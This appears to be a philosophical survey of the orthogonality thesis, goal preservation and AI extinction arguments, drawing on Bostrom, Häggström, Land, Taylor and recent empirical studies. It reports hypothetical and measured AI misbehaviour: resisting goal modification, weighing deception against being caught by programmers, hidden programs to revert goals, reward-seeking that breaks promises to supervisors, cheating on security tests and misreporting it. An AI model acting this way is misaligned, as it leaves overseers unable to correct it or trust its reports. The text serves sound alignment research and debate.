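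### Paperclips and other goals that survive

The paperclip machine's goal neither rests on a false belief nor conflicts with knowing the truth. Paperclips exist, and wanting them gives the machine no reason to avoid any truth. If it really wanted a high number on a counter, it would not be a paperclip machine, though it might still kill people to protect the counter.

The concept of a paperclip is a little vague. Once the machine knew more physics and engineering, it would have to decide whether a clip counts if it is a thousandth of a millimetre long, or made of plastic. Most answers would leave people no safer. One possible exception is the answer that a paperclip must be something people use to hold paper. A machine with this understanding of its goal would want to keep many people alive to use the clips.

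Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to a paperclip machine that was about to turn you into paperclips. If it was doing so because of an arithmetical error, you could point out the error. Otherwise, you would have to convince it that sparing you would eventually produce more paperclips. They argue that AIs may sometimes change their goals to get better treatment from others, but don't dispute that an AI could have a goal this pointless. In the published version, they add that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

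Diamonds are an even clearer case. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and measures success by how long carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others. This goal could still fail if protons turned out not to exist, but the definition already establishes that the heavier carbon used in radiocarbon dating counts. No comparable definition settles whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Arbital treats that as a similar problem of extending a concept to new cases, but with many more considerations.

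Tegmark concludes that the only goals certain to stay well defined as an AI learns are those stated in purely physical terms, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He sees no reason to expect any of them to guarantee human survival. If he is right, ontological crises threaten the goals people would want an AI to have more than they threaten many of the dangerous ones. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines Tegmark's challenge as one of four objections to the usual way of predicting AI behaviour from final goals, and finds the objections far from conclusive.

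Tegmark lists goals that physics could probably define, such as maximizing the universe's total computing capacity or the share of its matter in the form of *E. coli*. A machine could pursue either goal with complete knowledge, and either would give it a use for the atoms in people. Tegmark also lists maximizing an AI's ability to predict the future, though that goal might only lead the AI to a delusion box, where it controls its own observations. Another goal on the list is maximizing the share of matter in the form of human beings. This would give a machine a reason to keep people in existence, but only for the matter they contain.

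## Whether a rational agent has reason to keep its goals

A machine that wanted to turn as much matter as possible into *E. coli* could keep that goal no matter what it learned about physics. If it could rewrite its own program, it could also give the goal up. The stability version of the neutrality premise says that a fully informed agent would keep its final goal. The usual reason for accepting this version is that changing a goal is normally a bad way to achieve that goal.

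### The argument from the present goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

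Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips this year if it keeps its goal, including 10 today. If it instead switched its goal to making thumbtacks tomorrow, it would make today's 10 paperclips and then 5,000 thumbtacks. When it decides, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it gives the thumbtacks no weight, compares 1,000 paperclips with 10, and keeps its goal.

Häggström imagines a paperclip-making machine that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Although this goal is nobler than making thumbtacks, the machine would evaluate both in the same way, by how many paperclips adopting each would produce.

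The argument assumes that the agent looks ahead and judges what it sees by its present goal. Other agents could treat the same choice differently:

| How the agent judges the year | Keep the goal | Switch to thumbtacks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal throughout | 1,000 | 10 | Keep |
| Each day by that day's goal | 1,000 | 5,010 | Switch |
| By today's goal, counting today only | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

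An agent of the second kind resembles the "hedonistic" agents that would adopt a utility function that is very easy to satisfy. It would abandon the goal of human welfare as readily as the goal of making paperclips. An agent of the third kind has no reason to protect its goal, but it also has no reason to build a factory that opens next week, so it is unlikely to overpower anyone.

For agents of the first kind, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports a very strong version of the argument, in which an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it foresees would alter that function. "Never" is too strong, because changing its goal is sometimes the best way for an agent to get more paperclips. A claim about what usually happens is easier to defend, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even when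 the desires are random.

Bostrom thinks keeping its goal may matter more to a software agent than staying alive. The paperclip machine would replace itself, if it could, with a copy that had the same goal and would make 1,001 paperclips instead of 1,000, but it would refuse to be replaced by a faster machine whose goal was to make thumbtacks.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to cover agents with almost any final goal, so it has to work with means-rationality alone. An ends-rational agent might examine its goal and find no reason to keep it.

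In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all through the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she does something else, but by then she no longer has a goal that painting would serve. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

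An obvious reply is that Marian decided not to press the button while she still wanted a blue wall. She needed to keep that goal to get a blue wall, so she neglected a means to a goal she had at the time. Hume's theory of motivation seems to support this reply. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, describes it as the view that a person's desires determine which actions are rational for them, and that those desires can vary over time. What Marian does on the first evening should therefore depend on what she wants that evening.

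Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your end, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time she fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. In another example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. Southan says that she fails when judged by "the goal" but never when judged by "her goal".

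This exception is hard to accept. Suppose that on the first evening Marian can take either a pill that makes her sleep through the next day or one that makes her stop caring about the wall. The wall will be unfinished either way. That evening, she wants the wall to be blue. She isn't trying to avoid wanting a blue wall without having one. If the sleeping pill is a bad choice for someone who wants a blue wall, the other pill is equally bad.

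The exception makes more sense if a goal is an intention. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people often drop intentions without making a mistake. For example, someone who plans to learn Welsh may later decide not to. Some philosophers think instrumental rationality requires people either to take the means to an end or to give up the end, and this person meets that requirement by giving up the end. It is harder to justify dropping a goal in this way if the goal is a utility function, because the function can rank whole futures, including those in which the agent has acquired a different one. The paperclip machine's current utility function ranks a future with 10 paperclips below one with 1,000, even if the machine has a different function by then.

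The timing argument also assumes that if Marian is not irrational at any moment, she is not irrational at all. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Each time a student thinks about starting an essay, she might reasonably prefer to listen to the radio for ten more minutes, and so never write it. Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, holds that people with open-ended aims must sometimes pass up what they most prefer to do. However, the student wants to write the essay the whole time, whereas Marian stops wanting to paint. Tenenbaum's view therefore shows that the assumption needs defending, but it doesn't show that Marian is irrational.

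Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that dropping the goal is not irrational, and he doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals. Bostrom needs only the point that Southan accepts, because the extinction argument depends on what a machine would do. A machine that reliably chose whatever led to the most paperclips would normally keep its goal, even if dropping it would not be irrational.

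Human examples can make goal preservation look more like a requirement of reason than it is. A pacifist would refuse a drug that made him enjoy killing, partly because he thinks killing is wrong, but Southan points out that the instrumental argument can't rely on moral truths. A person who gives up a goal may also become less happy, while an AI without well-being would have no happiness to lose. Southan finds it plausible that AIs will protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because people build them to resemble humans in this respect. But that argument wouldn't cover every kind of superintelligence, whereas the instrumental argument was meant to.

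### When the present goal recommends a new one

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal sometimes has reason to change it. Bostrom describes four kinds of situation:

- *Signalling*: other agents can see what the machine wants and treat it accordingly. A machine that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let potential partners check that it has done so.
- *Other agents' preferences*: others may care what the machine's goals are, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
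- *Preferences about its own goals*: the machine may already want to become an agent that values compassion.
- *Storage costs*: part of a utility function may cost more to keep than it is worth. Suppose a rule about paperclips on Neptune takes up memory that could have become three paperclips. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of ever making a difference, and the difference would be 1,000 paperclips, it is worth only 0.001 of a paperclip and the machine should delete it.

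People also choose to change what they value. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly like children now. They may already want to become someone who loves a child that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change in what they value.

Häggström gives a more violent example. A far more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip machine, whose source code it can read, and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its paperclip goal.

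Häggström notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It doesn't seem to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach whose supporters hope that agents could make themselves immune to such blackmail. The kidnapper would have less reason to make the threat if it knew that the machine would refuse.

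Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, examine such cases in general. They think three conditions probably account for most of them:

1. The machine expects the change to make it better off by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met when changing the goal itself produces the benefit, which sometimes happens because others can see whether the machine has really changed it. This answers the objection that if acting like a machine with a different goal would produce more paperclips, the paperclip machine could act that way and keep its goal.

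They illustrate this with a game in which the machine wants a woman called Alice to be nice to it. To put numbers on the game, suppose the machine gains 100 paperclips if she is nice and nothing if she is mean, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 20. Once she has been nice, it can make more paperclips by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets nothing. Now suppose it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts the same as losing 50 paperclips. Alice knows it will now give her the reward, so she is nice. The machine ends up with 80 paperclips instead of none, so it does better by its original goal when it cares about promises for their own sake.

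Such changes don't always make an agent more honest. In another of the paper's games, the machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, and one who knows it is weak will destroy it. An attacker who can't tell will only raid the fields. If the machine cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal weakness. Suppose the machine loses 100 paperclips if the castle is destroyed and 30 if the fields are raided. It then loses 50 on average if it cannot lie, but always 30 if it is known to lie, so it does better if it remains able to lie.

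In a stranger example, a paperclip machine that expects to meet enemies could change its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and let the enemies find out. They would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of there being more paperclips.

### Whether these changes would protect people

How much a machine would change its goals depends on its surroundings, and Miller and colleagues describe three environments. If the machine is by far the most powerful agent, it has little reason to change its goals because it needn't worry about how others treat it. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes. If it competes with many similar machines and would be destroyed for doing slightly worse than they do, it may replace nearly all of its original goal with one suited to survival.

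They therefore split the orthogonality thesis in two. The strong thesis says that in *any* environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak thesis says that more or less any such combination is possible in *some* environment. In their examples, a machine's intelligence affects which changes to its goals it sees reason to make, which counts against the strong thesis but not the weak one. A brilliant machine that aims to make paperclips and has no rivals is still possible, and the standard extinction scenario involves such a machine.

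But a machine might change before it became so powerful, and the change might last. The paper opens with a story about a paperclip machine of roughly human intelligence whose programmers might switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was no longer afraid. So it changes its utility function instead, first to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, and later to give equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes able to.

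This is the most hopeful case in the paper, and it depends on the machine being unable to get away with pretending. Suppose a real change would lead to 3,000 paperclips in the long run, successful deception would lead to 9,000, and getting caught would lead to none. If $c$ is the chance of getting caught, the machine will choose the real change only when

$$9{,}000(1-c) < 3{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } c > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

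In the story, the machine considers pretending but decides it is too risky. A more capable machine, or one with less careful programmers, might pretend. A machine might also really change its goal but hide a program that would later change it back. Miller and colleagues expect machines to look for programs like this left by their past selves, since a machine that now cared about people would not want to return to caring only about paperclips.

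A series of changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would never have chosen under its original one. Suppose the paperclip machine forms an alliance with a thumbtack machine, and to build trust they both adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while agreement would leave 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared utility function, war is worth 100 and agreement is worth 200, so they agree, and the former paperclip machine now hates paperclips even though it made both changes voluntarily.

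When it first changed its goal, the agent could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standards of its original goal. But its partner might then have trusted it less, because the original goal would still have partly constrained the new one.

In each of these cases, the machine changes its goal because it learns that Alice will not trust it, that a kidnapper can read its code, or that memory is scarce. Each fact matters because of what the machine already wants. None of these machines changes its goal because it learns that the goal is bad. The new goal depends on who has power over the machine. If Häggström's kidnapper had wanted sand counted, the paperclip machine would have become a sand counter.

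The machine that wants to become compassionate is a partial exception, since it might learn that its other goals are cruel and drop them for that reason. But it already cared about being compassionate. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a paperclip machine could not likewise see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure of value. Häggström replied that if a machine switched for this reason, its final goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips.

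### If goals drift

These strategic changes show that the stability version is false for some agents in some environments. If Southan and colleagues are also right, means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal even when nobody is threatening it or bargaining with it. But their argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is human welfare. Being free to change its goal gives an agent no particular reason to adopt one that spares people, so the timing problem doesn't undermine the tendency version of the neutrality premise.

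Random drift could even make good goals rarer. Take a laboratory with 100 AI systems that all want people to live well. Each year, every system has a 10% chance of picking a new final goal at random from human welfare, paperclips, pi and sand, and it may pick the one it already has. After $n$ years, the expected number that want people to live well is

$$25 + 75 \times 0.9^n,$$

which is about 51 after ten years and 28 after thirty. If all 100 systems had started with paperclips, drift would have helped, but only because a quarter of the goals on the list were good for people. With one such goal in a thousand, the expected number of systems that had it would never reach even one in a thousand.

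A machine that didn't protect its goals might be easier to correct if programmers had given it the wrong one, but the timing problem isn't enough to show that machines would behave this way. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and a machine that was free to give up its goal could still resist programmers who tried to change it.

Goal drift also has to happen early enough to save anyone. A machine that aimed to make paperclips for one year and to promote human welfare after that could still kill everyone in the first year.

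## Whether training and competition tie goals to capability

In the laboratory where goals drifted, each system picked its new goal at random. Real AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, and they may later compete with one another for computers, money and power. Training or competition could make some goals common among capable machines and others rare, even if every combination of goal and intelligence is possible.

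Competition could tie goals to capability without changing any machine's goal. If the sand counters used all their hardware for counting and lost it to the other systems, every surviving system would be capable, and none would want to count sand. Strictly speaking, this would leave the tendency version of the neutrality premise intact. But the pattern would still matter for predicting what a superintelligence will want.

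### Land on intelligence as the only lasting goal

Omohundro and Bostrom treat survival, resources and better thinking as means that almost any agent would seek. The philosopher Nick Land thinks they are the only ends that matter. In a series of blog posts against the orthogonality thesis, he argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Eating, for instance, began as a way to stay alive, and people now enjoy it for its own sake. Land expects intelligence to win out over every other end, because an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence will outcompete any AI that serves some other purpose.

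His history is at least partly right, but it gives no special reason to expect intelligence to become an end. If evolution turns means into ends, it can do so with many of them, and people now value sweet food, gossip and winning at games for their own sake. In the same way, a machine trained to run a factory might end up with making paperclips as a goal in itself.

Land also has an argument that doesn't depend on competition. Defenders of goal preservation often imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could think the changes through. Gandhi has to decide whether he trusts anything more than intelligence to tell him what to do. Land calls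 the desire to take the pill the "will-to-think". He argues that refusing is self-defeating, since anyone who reasons their way to a refusal is already relying on thought.

As one of Land's readers pointed out, Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a way to become more intelligent with less risk of changing his values. Relying on thought to make a decision also doesn't commit anyone to wanting as much thought as possible, just as using a map doesn't commit a driver to buying a better one at any price. The paperclip machine would take the pill if it expected more paperclips to result, and refuse it otherwise.

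Land does not expect a superintelligence to be kind. He thinks the prospect of human extinction makes people afraid of his view but is no evidence against it. A machine whose highest goal was intelligence could build computers with the same land, metal and electricity that the paperclip machine would use.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that draws on Land, argues more narrowly that a machine that keeps reflecting and improving itself is unlikely to stay attached to a simple goal it picked up in training. Among agents competing in complicated environments, the essay argues, those with goals that lead directly to more intelligence and more options should have an advantage. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip machine could exist.

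The paperclip machine's rivals have an advantage because they don't have to maintain a simple goal. The paperclip machine has to keep its concept of a paperclip clear whenever its understanding of physics changes, and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. The author admits that it could do science and collect computers "for now", just as its rivals do, but doubts that it could keep up indefinitely.

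How soon it would fall behind depends on the cost. Suppose the machine grows as fast as a rival, except that each year it loses a fraction $c$ of its resources to maintaining its goal. After $n$ years, its size relative to the rival's is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

If $c$ is 1%, the machine will be half the rival's size after 69 years. If $c$ is one in a million, this will take about 693,000 years. The essay doesn't estimate $c$, which may be tiny for a goal like making diamonds, since a machine can define diamonds in terms of particles.

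Selection also requires competitors. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström expected competition to replace nearly all of a machine's goal only when it had many similar rivals. A machine with a simple goal might defeat its rivals early and stop new ones from appearing. The essay's author considers this the strongest objection, and replies that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't predict. But this explains only why the machine would stay intelligent in order to make paperclips, not why it would start to value intelligence for its own sake.

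The author also cites human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is some evidence that simple drives broaden as intelligence increases. But they have broadened in many directions, including, in another of the author's examples, an obsession with chess that ruins some people's lives.

Competition might not favor more intelligent agents. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their environments, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves and changed quickly might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

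Other commenters complained that defenders of orthogonality had never denied the essay's claim. They took even the strong form of the thesis to be about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch in a world without competitors. On this reading, building a machine to pursue a given goal would involve no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. They said nobody had claimed that every goal was equally likely to emerge from competition, and one commenter called that idea trivially false.

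The commenters are right about how Bostrom and Arbital word the thesis, but most respondents to the first informal poll about it seem to have understood it as something close to the claim the essay attacks. The two sides hardly disagree about actual machines. Both expect competition to favour some goals over others, and the essay's author says explicitly that love for humans is not one of the favoured goals.

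### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, whose work the essay also uses, rejects both Land's position and the strong form of orthogonality. Strong orthogonality implies that goals stay the same as intelligence increases, while Land's "diagonal" view implies that they converge on a single point. Taylor's 2024 obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change what agents value without bringing them all to the same values.

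One of her arguments is about coherence. Calculating expected utility perfectly is far too much work in any complicated environment, so agents with little intelligence will have inconsistent beliefs and preferences, and very intelligent agents should have more consistent ones. This would connect intelligence to preferences, but it wouldn't rule out a very intelligent agent wanting paperclips.

A second argument is that beliefs and values can be hard to tell apart. An agent's choices depend on its probabilities multiplied by its utilities, so two agents will always act alike if, for every action $a$ and every way the world might be $w$,

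$$P(w)\,U(a,w) = P'(w)\,U'(a,w).$$

Suppose a machine can demolish a shed to make paperclips. It thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is inside, and it values a person as much as 100 paperclips, so it will demolish the shed if it can get more than 10 paperclips. A second machine thinks the chance is only 1%, but it multiplies all its utilities by 10 if the shed is occupied and by about 0.91 if it is empty. It will also demolish the shed for more than 10 paperclips. If both machines look inside and find someone, both will demolish the shed only for more than 100. Nobody could tell from their choices which machine thought the shed was more likely to be occupied and which gave more weight to what happens if it is.

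Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too, though she considers this argument weaker than her first. The second machine's values are very odd, because it values a paperclip eleven times as much when someone is in the shed. An engineer who could inspect both programs might have good reason to describe them differently. The ambiguity makes no difference to the person in the shed, because both machines behave the same way.

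Taylor's third argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities come from a betting market among a growing number of computer programs. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the starting assumptions, and the market can settle on different probabilities for them, which counts against the idea that all intelligent agents would end up agreeing. But these probabilities shift over time as the market makes them fit its other probabilities. If a machine represented the values of outcomes as statements of this kind, more thinking would probably change its values without determining what they would finally be.

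She also doubts that engineers can keep goals and beliefs in separate parts of a machine. A system that searches through an enormous number of programs for good predictors may find one that is a capable agent with its own goals, and that agent may take over. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build the paperclip machine by connecting a predictor to a list of preferences. But that agent would have goals too, and the argument is no reason to think they would be better for people.

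Taylor's last main argument starts from the observation that people who think hard about their values tend to notice that they have been treating similar things differently, and to correct this. For example, someone might stop caring whether a person's body is made of the same atoms as before. People who spend years on such questions may have been unusual to begin with, but the effect seems real. It gives less reason to expect a machine that already values every paperclip equally to change its values, since the machine is making few arbitrary distinctions.

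Taylor's rough guess is that the line relating intelligence to values is only three degrees away from Land's diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what this number measures. She does not think a superintelligence would have to be good. A commenter added that as long as superintelligences can end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

### Rewards and the skills they produce

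No existing system has anything close to ideal knowledge, so experiments on AI can't test the stability version of the neutrality premise. But they can show whether goals and capability have changed together in the systems trained so far.

Dung thinks current training methods give some support to the view that a system's goals are independent of its capability. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, as long as rewards aren't too rare. For example, some programs trained to play video games have become skilled at something meaningless, moving in circles forever to collect points instead of playing the game as intended.

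Dung holds that the reward function fixes a system's final goal, where a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, but this is open to doubt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. When the coin is at the right-hand end of a level, both habits earn the reward, so designers can't tell from the score alone which one the agent has learned. This ambiguity makes it harder for them to choose a system's goals and gives them no reason to expect good ones.

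Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. A system rewarded only for making paperclips might never learn any history. If broad abilities require particular kinds of reward, that requirement would indirectly restrict a system's goals. Language models partly avoid this problem because they get most of their general knowledge from predicting text, before reinforcement learning begins. Engineers can therefore apply a narrow reward to a system that already knows a great deal, though the text may already have given it some preferences.

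### Whether larger models want the same things

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward the first.

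Because the answers varied, they gave each event an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and chose the numbers that best predicted the answers. For two events A and B, the formula compares the gap between the averages with the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}.$$

The probability that the model prefers A is then the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the average utilities of two events differ by 1 and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the event with the higher average about 84% of the time.

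The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three preferences formed a cycle like the coffee drinker's. They also gave some sign of acting on their preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked them open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also had more similar preferences. This suggests that more knowledge goes with particular preferences, which would count against the tendency version. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes largely from the models having trained on much of the same text. Models that learn more from the same text may pick up more of its opinions along with its facts. A better test would compare equally capable models trained on very different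 texts.

The preferences that the models shared were not especially moral. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with capability. The more capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as the argument for goal preservation predicts.

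This evidence is mainly stated preferences. A model that chooses the parrot may never do anything to get one, so its answer is weak evidence about what it would pursue. Even if the answers do show what a model would pursue, its preferences can be changed. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. If retraining can change a model's preferences without much changing its capability, then its capability did not determine them.

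### Learning to please the grader

Companies now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic grader can score. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, an outside observer can't tell which the model has learned.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

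| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues put these beliefs into documents because a model that read them in its instructions might recognise a test or not believe them. They found a similar trend in 14 coding tests where the grader supposedly preferred harmless style choices, such as double quotation marks. The late version was more inclined to follow the grader, but its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

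The two late copies acted differently because they had different beliefs about what the grader wanted, but they may have been pursuing the same thing. A machine can likewise switch to aluminium wire when it learns that aluminium is cheaper, without changing its goal. The experiment doesn't show whether the grader's approval was the copies' final goal. A model might seek approval only to avoid being changed, and it would then have no reason to seek approval once nobody could change it.

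The late version had also been trained more than the early one, so its stronger response to the grader could be a direct effect of the rewards rather than a result of knowing more. Not every model responds this way. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

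Varied training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training includes more kinds of task. Roughly, a useful habit helps in only one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. If each kind of task doubles the strength of whatever way of thinking earns a reward there, then after eleven kinds of task, a habit that works in one has doubled once and reward-seeking has doubled eleven times. Reward-seeking has gained a relative advantage of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, enough to overtake a habit that began a thousand times stronger.

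If real training works like this, it would tie capability to a particular kind of goal, because varied training is also a good way to produce broad skills. Dung's open question might then have an unwelcome answer, that broad skills favour an interest in reward over an interest in human welfare. But the doubling in this example is an assumption, and researchers are only beginning to measure such pressures in real systems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. A trait can become more common without being a final goal, since a model may cheat more often for many reasons.

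### When narrow training spreads

Training on one kind of behaviour can also change others. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and to a version of it trained to cheat on tests to get high rewards. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average for the original model and 86 points for the version trained to cheat.

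They also cite experiments from 2025 in which training models to cheat in this way made them behave worse in response to unrelated requests, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Telling the model to cheat during training, so that cheating no longer goes against its developers' instructions, reduces the effect but doesn't always prevent it. So what a model learns seems to depend on how the training presents the cheating, as well as on the cheating itself.

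These results count against the idea that a model's goals and habits are separate parts that engineers can adjust one at a time. They are consistent with Railton's suggestion that a system's ethics may be entangled with the rest of what it learns. But Railton hoped that greater intelligence would bring better values, and here a small amount of extra training made models behave worse even though they kept almost all their knowledge. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the models had acquired a new final goal or had only learned to act out a different character.

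Capable models also cheat when nobody has specifically trained them to. The British government's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. A system can evidently be very skilled and still break rules its designers care about.

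The cheating is harder to interpret as evidence about goals. When UK AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often described the cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Explaining the rules might stop a model that had misunderstood them, but a model that understood them and cared only about finishing the task would have no reason to stop unless cheating made it less likely to finish.

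## How much of the premise the extinction argument needs

A model that cheats on a cybersecurity test is a long way from a machine that kills everyone. People who think AI could cause human extinction give different explanations of how AI could get from one to the other, and some need far less of the neutrality premise than others.

### What the arguments conclude

Müller and Cannon's two-premise version concludes only that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which could be small. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests more strongly that existential catastrophe may be the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. He reasons that the machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to take resources and remove threats. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further. It says that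 if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It lists as a separate point that such a system is very likely to have the wrong goals.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that seeks power. In Thorstad's restatement, slightly reworded here, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
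2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than to build agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. As a result, humanity will lose all its power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's own version, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so someone who gives each an 80% chance should give the conclusion about 26%. No premise says that intelligence can be combined with any goal. The third requires that capable agents with wrong goals be possible, but it is mainly a claim about engineering.

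*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. ("Destroy" here includes leaving very few people alive, or leaving people unable to control their own lives.) The paper describes four main ways humanity might survive. Such systems may be too hard to build, or humanity may ban them. If they do exist, their goals may not lead them to destroy humanity (the paper's term for this is "alignment"), or people may manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

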